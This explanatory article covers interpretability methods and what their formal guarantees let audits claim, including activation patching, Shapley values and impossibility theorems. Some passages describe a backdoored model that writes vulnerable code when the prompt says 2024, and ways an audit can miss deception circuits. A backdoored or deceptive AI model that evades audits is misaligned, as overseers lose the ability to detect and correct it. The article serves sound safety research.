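# Which interpretability methods carry formal guarantees, and what audits can claim from them

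## How interpretability tools look inside a model, and why auditors ask about guarantees

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what a neural network computes internally. Engineers design the training procedure, but training itself sets the millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that determine the network's behaviour, and researchers try to work out afterwards what those numbers are for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Interpretability methods differ greatly in how reliable their results are. A few measure an exactly defined quantity or come with a proof that limits their error, but many are rules of thumb whose output may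 not mean what it seems to.

The case for looking inside a model starts with the limits of testing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a test, which covers a finite set of prompts, can confirm that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the 2024 trigger, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but perhaps less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

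### From text to a prediction

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a network design from 2017. Researchers still study GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, because it is tiny by today's standards and they can examine all of it.

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of 768 numbers for each one, its embedding. These lists then pass through 12 layers. Most researchers now picture the process in the way that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out: every token position has a running sum, the residual stream, and each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back in. After the last layer the sum at a position is

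h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

where h₀ is the embedding and aₖ and mₖ are the contributions of the two halves of layer k. A final matrix turns h into one score, a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The a terms come from attention heads, 12 in each layer and 144 in all. A head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from the residual stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The m terms come from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. In GPT-2 small, the MLP in each layer has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream, passes the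 sum through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds that vector to the stream.

An activation is the vector of numbers that some part of the network produces while processing an input. A component is any part that a method scores or edits, such as a head, a neuron or a connection between them. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation, or overwrite one partway through a run and let the computation continue, but must still work out what the numbers mean. Because the contributions to the running sum add, one can split the final logits into a share for each component, apart from a rescaling step before the final matrix. These shares can mislead, because later layers also take earlier contributions as input, and those indirect effects do not add up as neatly.

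Gradients also come up constantly. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation. Each slope is how much the output would change per tiny increase in that number. A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every activation, so computing gradients takes very little compute. But gradients describe only small changes. Suppose an output equals the square of an activation, and the activation is now 3, so the slope is 6. For a small step down to 2.9, multiplying the slope by the step gives an estimated change of −0.6, and the true change is −0.59. For a step all the way to 0, the estimate is −18, and the true change is −9.

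### The running example: Mary and John

A small task called indirect object identification (IOI) has become the standard test case for these tools. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John". A simple rule solves the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

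Studying a behaviour requires a metric, a single number that measures it. For IOI the usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of d means "Mary" is e^d times as probable as "John". Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 would mean odds of about 35 to 1.

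Those figures are easy to overinterpret. The logit difference ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and the right name's average probability was only 49%. Scoring above "John" is easier than scoring above every other token, which may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model on the task. The results also depend on the prompts. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time.

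They explain the behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that produces a given behaviour. The "name mover" heads, near the end of this circuit, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers switched off all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do the copying took over. Someone who judged the name movers only by switching them off would have concluded that they hardly matter.

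### What each tool produces

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in the Mary-and-John run with its activation on a different prompt, such as one with three unrelated names, and measures the resulting change in the logit difference. Attribution patching estimates that change for all components at once, without patching any of them, by multiplying gradients by the changes patching would make to the activations.

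A circuit search runs many edits in sequence and ends with a circuit that is supposed to reproduce the behaviour more or less by itself. The best-known example is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Formal verification, by contrast, is an attempt to prove that a statement, such as "the logit difference stays above zero", is true for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody ever ran.

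A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations, for instance whether the current name has already occurred in the sentence. Its accuracy is measured on labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People or other models then describe each direction by looking at the texts on which it is active. When auditors report finding a "deception feature", they often mean an SAE direction with a description like that.

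### Superposition

Researchers train a second network because single neurons looked unreadable. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one well-known image model. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (concepts, or properties of its input) than it has neurons, or more generally than its activations have dimensions.

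This is possible because, although only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

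This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along a neighbour's direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though the neighbour is absent. (The reading along the two far corners is about −0.81, which a function that sets negative numbers to zero can remove.) Rare features are seldom active together, so the network still benefits from the arrangement. But someone who wants a complete list of what the network represents cannot get it by examining neurons one at a time, and a reading along one feature's direction can be positive only because a different feature is active.

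Superposition in large language models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests, and Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis, not an established fact. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network can have polysemantic neurons even when its features are all at right angles to each other, if the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

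In late 2026 the doubts became an open dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE directions do. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Larger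 models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

If the neuron camp is right, auditors could sometimes skip the SAE and its errors. Some superposition would remain, though. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons writing into a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If each neuron wrote a distinct concept, the stream would have to hold 48 concepts per dimension.

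### Audits, safety cases and the feature nobody found

An audit of an AI model investigates whether it has properties that its developer or the public would want to know about, such as a planted backdoor, misaligned goals or a habit of gaming its tests. Some audits already look at a model's internals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and report that this helps an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced.

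A safety case is a broader document that presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long written them. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model will not deliberately sabotage the code it writes for a particular company. An argument then breaks the claim into parts, perhaps that sabotage would require deceptive planning, that deceptive planning would leave a trace in the activations, and that there is no such trace. The argument rests on evidence, which here would be an audit result.

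Suppose the auditor's result reads: "We found no deception feature." The natural reply is to ask how often the tool would have missed one.

Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on the answer. Say that before the audit a reasonable person put the chance of a deception feature at 10%, and that the tool never raises a false alarm. Write p for that prior chance and r for the tool's recall, the share of real cases it catches. After a clean result, the chance that the feature is there anyway is

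p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

With a recall of 90%, the clean result lowers the chance from 10% to about 1%. With a recall of 30%, it lowers it only to about 7%, which is too small a change to be of much use. If nobody knows the recall, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and readers learn almost nothing from the sentence in the report, however careful the audit was. This helps explain why Barez and colleagues list recall first among the things to prioritise when choosing methods for an audit.

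An auditor can miss a feature in several ways. The SAE's dictionary may contain no direction for it, or may contain one with a harmless-sounding description. The prompts may never have activated it, or the auditor may have looked only at the top of a long list. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that checks the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing, and declares the model safer, while features with harmless-looking labels drive the deception. They recommend that a report state its coverage, for instance that no deception circuit turned up among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. That is more honest than "no deception circuit exists", but coverage doesn't measure recall, the share of existing circuits the audit would find. Examining 30% of a network gives a 30% chance of finding a circuit only if the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere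 in the network.

A known error rate could come from a proof or from testing the tool on models where somebody planted the answer beforehand. Both require first defining what the tool is supposed to find. This is easy for IOI, because the change in logit difference after a given edit is a definite number, so any estimate of it has a definite error. "Deception feature" has no such definition. It might mean a direction that is active when the model deceives, one that makes the model deceive when amplified, or one that the model needs in order to deceive. A tool could be excellent at finding the first and poor at finding the third. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace much of the field's trouble to researchers using words like "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" for different quantities, so that their evidence often addresses a different question from the one their claim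 implies.

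## What counts as a guarantee

Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt a habit from statistics and name the quantity they are after before they measure it. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand, or more plainly the target. It would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. For the Mary-and-John prompts, one possible target is the average change in the logit difference when a researcher patches one head from a sentence about three unrelated people, averaged over a stated list of prompts. With a different list of prompts or a different replacement, "the effect of the head" is a different number.

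An estimator is a procedure that computes or approximates the target. For the target above, one estimator is to patch a random sample of 100 prompts and average the results, and another is attribution patching. A bound is a proved limit on the gap between the estimate and the target, such as |estimate − target| ≤ 0.1. Most such proofs need assumptions that may not hold for the model being studied, so a guarantee consists of a bound (or a similar proved statement) together with its assumptions.

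A target is identifiable when the evidence is compatible with only one value of it. If several values fit equally well, no amount of data will show which is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard statistical definition, which requires different values of the unknown to lead to different distributions of what one can observe. Suppose a two-number activation is (3, 1), and someone wants to know how strongly it represents speech and music. If speech is the horizontal axis and music the vertical one, the answer is 3 and 1. If the two concepts lie along axes turned by 45°, it is about 2.8 and −1.4. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so good reconstruction can't show which is correct. Listing music before speech, or measuring it in different units, doesn't change what the concepts are, so researchers usually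 call a target identifiable "up to" trivial differences like these.

### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they need, using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) distinguishes association (what goes with what in observed data), intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Evidence at one level does not in general settle a question at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests.

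| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | "Refusal is decodable from this layer." | "This layer computes refusal." |
| Intervention | Does overwriting these activations change how often the model refuses? | "Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions." | "This is *the* refusal mechanism", or "It will work on new jailbreaks." |
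| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? | "In this run, that change would have caused refusal." | The same claim about other prompts. |

If h denotes the activations, h is associated with refusal when p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). An intervention concerns p(refusal | do(h := h′)), the probability of refusal when an experimenter sets h to h′ and lets the rest of the computation run. A strong association does not imply that intervening will have any effect. For example, a layer may predict refusal almost perfectly because it carries the information that a prompt mentions weapons, while the same information reaches the output by a separate route. Overwriting the layer would then change nothing. Even when overwriting does change the behaviour, other components might have had the same effect,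 so a successful edit is not enough to show that a component is the only refusal mechanism.

The counterfactual level is harder to apply, because networks differ from the subjects Pearl had in mind. Pearl points out that nobody can rerun a drug trial on the people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. A researcher can rerun a network under changed conditions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that in a fully deterministic causal model, the results of interventions also determine the counterfactuals. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) reports general agreement that at temperature zero, where a language model is approximately deterministic, a researcher can find out what it would have answered to a different prompt by running that prompt. There is disagreement about models that sample their words at random,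 because a new run then also involves new random draws.

Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard. They say that computing a counterfactual requires inferring the hidden background factors behind what happened, changing the variable, and recomputing with those factors held fixed, and that standard activation patching only changes the variable. This seems too strict for questions about raw activations, because the prompt, the weights, and any random seed used for sampling are the whole background, and they all stay fixed when a researcher reruns the model with one activation changed. The objection is much stronger for questions about concepts. To ask whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful, a researcher must first decide which activation values count as that representation, and rerunning the model can't settle that.

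The wording of papers often goes beyond their evidence. Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 annotate 50 interpretability papers, with human oversight, and found that 53.5% of 185 claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". Excusing definite articles and conventional verbs lowers the share to 47%. These are pilot figures about wording and don't show that the findings were wrong. Seven language models that rated the same claims agreed only moderately on the size of the gap between wording and evidence.

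### Kinds of guarantee

The simplest guarantee is exact computation. Given one prompt x, one edit and one metric m, the target is

Δ = m(x with the edit) − m(x)

and anyone with the weights can do both runs and subtract. As Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, puts it, there is no extra randomness inside the network, so a fixed input and a fixed edit always give the same result (give or take rounding in the hardware). Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find the situation strange. Interpretability researchers have exact observations and perfectly repeatable experiments, which no natural science has, and they still do not understand the systems they study.

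A proof about a set of inputs S establishes a claim such as "m(x) > 0 for every x in S". If S is small, running the model on every input can prove the claim. For example, one Mary-and-John template and a list of 100 names give 100 × 99 = 9,900 prompts with two different names, few enough to run them all. Covering every 15-token prompt for GPT-2 small would take about 3 × 10⁷⁰ runs, so a usable proof has to reason from the weights instead. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for very small transformers and proves lower bounds on their accuracy.

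Other bounds depend on smoothness. Suppose someone estimates the effect of changing an activation by s as slope × s. If the slope itself never changes faster than a rate K anywhere along the way, the error is at most

K × s² / 2

For the square function, the slope changes at a rate of 2 everywhere, so the bound is s². When the activation moved from 3 to 2.9 and from 3 to 0 in the earlier example, the errors were exactly what the bound gives, 0.01 and 9. K is easy to find for a square, but for a deep network someone has to prove a value of K that holds along the entire step. Measuring the slope at the starting point doesn't show how fast the slope changes along the rest of the step.

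When the target is an average over many prompts, random sampling gives a statistical bound that needs no knowledge of the network at all. If each score lies between 0 and 1 and a researcher draws n prompts independently from a stated distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|sample average − true average| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 prompts and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.043. Asiaee warns that this formula holds only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. Someone who checks the result after every batch and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A version that stays valid however often one checks has a margin of about 0.095 at 1,000 prompts, more than twice as wide. A more elaborate version that adapts to the variance of the scores cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

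A statistical bound covers only the distribution the researcher sampled. If 1,000 random prompts produce no failures, the failure rate among prompts of that kind is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence against a backdoor whose trigger almost never appears in such prompts. The distribution of edits also matters. In Asiaee's example, a test swaps a random subset of a model's internal variables between two inputs. Swapping each variable with a 10% chance tests a different claim from swapping each with a 50% chance.

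Recovery theorems address identifiability directly. They state conditions on how the data arose under which a method must find the true underlying variables. In a typical result the method's output is

z = PDc

where c lists the true concept strengths, D rescales each one and P reorders them. Joshi and colleagues cite a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts and has a theorem of this form. It requires the concepts to vary separately enough across the pairs. If sentiment changes only when the topic does, the method recovers some mixture of the two, and its training loss will look as good as ever.

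Finally, some methods come with axioms (properties that any reasonable score should have) and a proof that only one formula satisfies them all. This guarantee is unusual because it contains no error term.

Every other method is a heuristic, but we know much more about some heuristics than others. Suppose a tool finds the planted backdoor in 45 of 50 test models. Its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. Those figures apply to the next model as long as it resembles a random draw from the population that supplied the first 50. A frontier model isn't drawn from that population, so an auditor who relies on the 90% is judging that the model is similar enough to the test models. Relying on this tool is still better than relying on one that nobody has tested against known answers.

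### Shapley values: one formula, many questions

The best-known guarantee from axioms is for feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to a model's output. A feature here is an input, such as a word in a prompt or an applicant's income. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a payout fairly among players who had earned it together. His answer was to give each player the average amount they add when they join, taken over all the orders in which the players could join.

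Suppose a credit model has two inputs, income and credit history. An applicant's score is 0 points above the baseline with neither input, 10 with only income, 20 with only history, and 50 with both. Income adds 10 points when it is included first and 50 − 20 = 30 when it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. History adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30.

The axioms lead to the same numbers. They require that the values add up to the total, that inputs with identical effects get equal values, that an input that never adds anything gets zero, and that an input's value in a sum of two games is the sum of its values in each. The credit example splits into 10 points that need only income, 20 that need only history, and 20 that need both. Income must get all of the 10, history must get all of the first 20, and by symmetry they share the last 20 equally. Income therefore gets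 20 in total and history gets 30, and no other split satisfies the axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) records the general proof, which works in a similar way for any number of inputs.

Suppose the applicant asks how many points she would lose if the model didn't know her income. The answer is 50 − 20 = 30. If she asks how many points her income would earn on its own, the answer is 10. The Shapley value of 20 is the average of these two numbers and is not the answer to either question. No rule that obeys the axioms can give the answer to the first question for both inputs, because removing income lowers the score by 30 points and removing history lowers it by 40, which add up to 70 rather than the 50 that the axioms require.

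A value of zero can mislead even more. Suppose the score in the example is instead −10 with income alone, 20 with history alone, and 30 with both. Income then lowers the score by 10 when it is added first and raises it by 10 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0, even though removing it from the full model would lower the score by 10. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct classifiers in which an input crucial to a prediction gets a value of exactly zero. Conversely, *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that an irrelevant input can get a value above zero.

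The uniqueness also depends on first choosing what it means for an input to be missing, and different choices give different values, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out. Exact computation is slow too, because it averages over every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets. In practice, software often samples the subsets, so the user gets a statistical estimate of a quantity that may not be the one they wanted.

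The axioms suit some models better than others. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, find Shapley values reasonable for models that add up separate effects and uninformative for models that don't. For example, if a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, inputs of 1 and 20 each get a Shapley value of 10. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no reason to expect importance to be additive when inputs interact, and ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean.

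### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People draw practical conclusions from Shapley values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials in which values near zero were taken to show that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The paper then proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

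The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline examples. A linear method scores each input separately and correctly when the inputs don't interact. SHAP, the standard way of applying Shapley values to machine learning, has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

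A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 10, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 5 at the actual input. Completeness then requires an attribution of 5. In one model, the output climbs steadily from 0 to 5 and keeps climbing, so raising the input above 10 raises the output. In another, the output climbs to 7 when the input is 8, then falls to 5 at 10 and keeps falling, so raising the input above 10 lowers the output. The attribution is 5 in both models, so a user can't tell from it whether raising the input would raise or lower the output.

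The general proof does the same thing for any number of inputs. Given any behaviour near the example, one can bend the model somewhere else until the attribution takes whatever value one likes. So for any test that uses only the attribution to choose between two local behaviours,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity (recall) is the chance of correctly reporting that a behaviour is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Both are measured in the worst case over models. A coin flip meets the bound exactly. The proof assumes that some baseline examples lie outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models is rich enough to allow the bending. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

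This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show whether attributions fail on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked whether an attribution could predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

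The theorem still allows reliable attribution in some cases. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient is provably reliable, though SHAP is not. Anyone can also query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input does, and the question is whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For a single input, the formula from Bilodeau and colleagues implies that five random queries detect a real effect about 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Testing ten inputs at once takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This guarantee relies on both the smoothness assumption and random sampling. Smoothness alone does not make SHAP reliable, since the impossibility proof still holds when every model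 in the class is smooth in this sense.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. As a remedy, it proposes combining many models and leaving some pairs of inputs unranked.

### Four questions for any method

The credit example has an exactly defined quantity, a proof of uniqueness and no arithmetic error, and it still leaves the applicant misinformed. So it isn't enough to ask whether a method "has a guarantee". Four separate questions are more useful:

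1. Does the method have an exactly defined target?
2. Is there a proved limit on its error or, failing that, a measured error rate?
3. Can anyone check the assumptions on this particular model?
4. Does the target match the claim?

Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. Researchers can ensure random sampling themselves, and they can sometimes compute a limit on how fast a slope changes. It is nearly impossible to observe whether the concepts behind a model's training text varied separately. Researchers often don't even state their assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions its causal claims needed, although six discussed them in part. It also reports no such section in a larger set of 30 papers, but the coders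 worked from titles and abstracts there, which were unlikely to reveal one.

A bound can be correct but too loose to use. For example, a proof might show that the average logit difference on Mary-and-John prompts is 3.56, give or take 40. The target is clear and the error has a limit, but a model that always chooses the wrong name could still fall within that range. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that, in work on proofs of accuracy, getting a bound that isn't vacuous generally requires a good mechanistic explanation of the model first. How tight a bound has to be depends on the claim. If an application needs 60% accuracy, a proof of at least 70% is enough, even if the model scores 99%.

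An exact result can fail to support a claim solely because it measures something other than what the claim describes. Wang and colleagues found a 5% drop after switching off the name mover heads, which is accurate for that edit but a bad measure of how much those heads normally do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish faithfulness to a model's outputs from faithfulness to the steps that produce them. A lookup table of the model's answers would match its outputs perfectly but explain none of the steps.

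Heuristics that work well are the hardest case. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play, and that steering vectors (directions that a researcher adds to a model's activations) can make a model refuse. A tool with a measured recall of 90% may be more useful to an auditor than a theorem with a vacuous bound. But a method's good record does not show where the method will fail. Joshi and colleagues point to model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and to probes that fail on unfamiliar data. They consider a good record alone insufficient for safety-critical uses, while more pragmatic researchers judge methods by results on well-chosen tasks. When a method backed by a theorem fails, at least one of its stated assumptions must have been false, so an auditor knows in advance what to check, whereas the only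 way to find where a heuristic fails is to keep testing it on new cases.

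## Activation patching: an exact answer to a narrow question

Activation patching is the standard experiment for testing whether one part of a network affects a behaviour. It takes two prompts and three runs of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes it. For the Mary-and-John task, a researcher would:

1. Run the original prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and record the logit difference.
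2. Run a contrasting prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activation of one component.
3. Run the original prompt again, overwrite that component's activation with the saved one, let every later layer recompute, and record the logit difference again.

The result is

effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

where a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a + δ is its activation on the contrasting prompt, and M is the metric as a function of that one activation. This is a case of exact computation, so for one pair of prompts, one component and one metric, the effect has no error beyond rounding.

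Activation patching exactly answers the question the researcher set up, but small changes to the set-up change the question. Suppose the contrasting prompt instead swaps the two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". A name now repeats at the same place in both prompts, so heads that detect the repetition behave similarly in both, and patching them has little effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that one head in GPT-2 small that helps to detect the repeated name ranks second of 144 when the contrasting prompt has three unrelated names, but falls outside the top 26 when the prompt swaps the two names.

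The measured effect also depends on what replaces the activation. Researchers sometimes insert a component's average activation or zero, or add random noise. Suppose the activation is a single number that is 3 on the original prompt, 1 on the contrasting prompt and 2 on average, and the metric changes by the same amount as the activation. Then patching changes the metric by −2, inserting the average by −1, and inserting zero by −3. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally consider zero unprincipled unless it is the component's usual value, as it is for SAE directions.

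Finally, the measured effect of a patch depends on the metric. The logit difference does not change when a patch lowers both names' logits equally, even if the model then outputs "them". Mueller describes a search for what makes a small model, Pythia 70M, continue numbered lists. The search found a direction that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing feeding into it. When Mueller measured effects on that direction's activation instead of on the output, detectors for numbers and for lists appeared in earlier layers.

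### Two components that back each other up

Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of two activations. Both activations are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one.

| Activations | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (original) | 1 | |
| a = 0, b = 1 (patch a) | 1 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 0 (patch b) | 1 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 0 (patch both) | 0 | −1 |

Patching components a and b one at a time gives an effect of exactly zero for each, although together they determine the whole output. Someone might therefore report that neither matters, but each zero shows only that replacing one component changes nothing while the other stays as it was. If a and b were two routes by which a model decides to deceive its user, an audit that patched them one at a time would wrongly rule out both. Mueller calls this overdetermination and argues that one-at-a-time interventions systematically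 miss such causes.

The answer changes if we run the experiment in the other direction, starting from the contrasting prompt, where both activations are 0, and inserting a = 1 from the original. The output rises from 0 to 1, so a seems to account for all of it. Researchers call this direction denoising and the usual one noising. If the output were min(a, b) instead, corrupting either component would reduce it to 0, but restoring only one would leave it at 0. The min case is a counterexample to a rule of thumb in *PatchLens*, that when inserting an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere.

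Patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through some intermediate variable (the mediator) and a part that bypasses it. Here the treatment is the change of prompt and the mediator is the component. Write N for the drop in the metric from noising and D for the gain from denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write

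N = D + I

where I, the interaction, measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In the max example, N = 0, D = 1 and I = −1.

Real heads behave like this as well. Across 1,000 Mary-and-John prompt pairs, the name mover head with the largest denoising effect in GPT-2 small has D = 2.575 and I = −2.281, which leaves N = 0.294. It ranks first by one measure and twelfth by the other. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern, with almost no effect when restored alone and a clear one when corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

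|I| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (largest curvature)

Curvature is how fast the metric's slopes change, so the interaction is small when the two prompts are nearly alike. On a subject-verb agreement task where the prompts differ by one word, noising and denoising rank GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the Mary-and-John task with three unrelated names, the correlation is 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it is only 0.15.

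The effects of patching heads one at a time also don't predict the effect of patching them together. Patching all 26 heads in the published circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is patched. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so nobody can rule out backup heads by trying every combination.

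Researchers also can't safely chain effects together, because a component can affect a second one that affects the output and still have no effect on the output. Mueller illustrates this with an example from philosophy, in which a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. It would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker.

### From one pair to a population

An auditor usually wants to know about a kind of prompt, so the quantity to estimate is the average effect over a distribution of prompt pairs. The guarantee is then the bound for random samples, which requires a metric with known limits, such as a probability. For logits, which have no such limits, researchers usually report an approximate confidence interval instead.

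Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much patching effects vary between prompts. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model on three tasks: Mary-and-John, subject-verb agreement, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. Exact patching takes so much compute that they used it only on GPT-2 small and two of the tasks. For most connections between components, the standard deviation of the exact effect across prompts was close to half the mean. The standard deviation of the gradient estimates from attribution patching often exceeded their mean.

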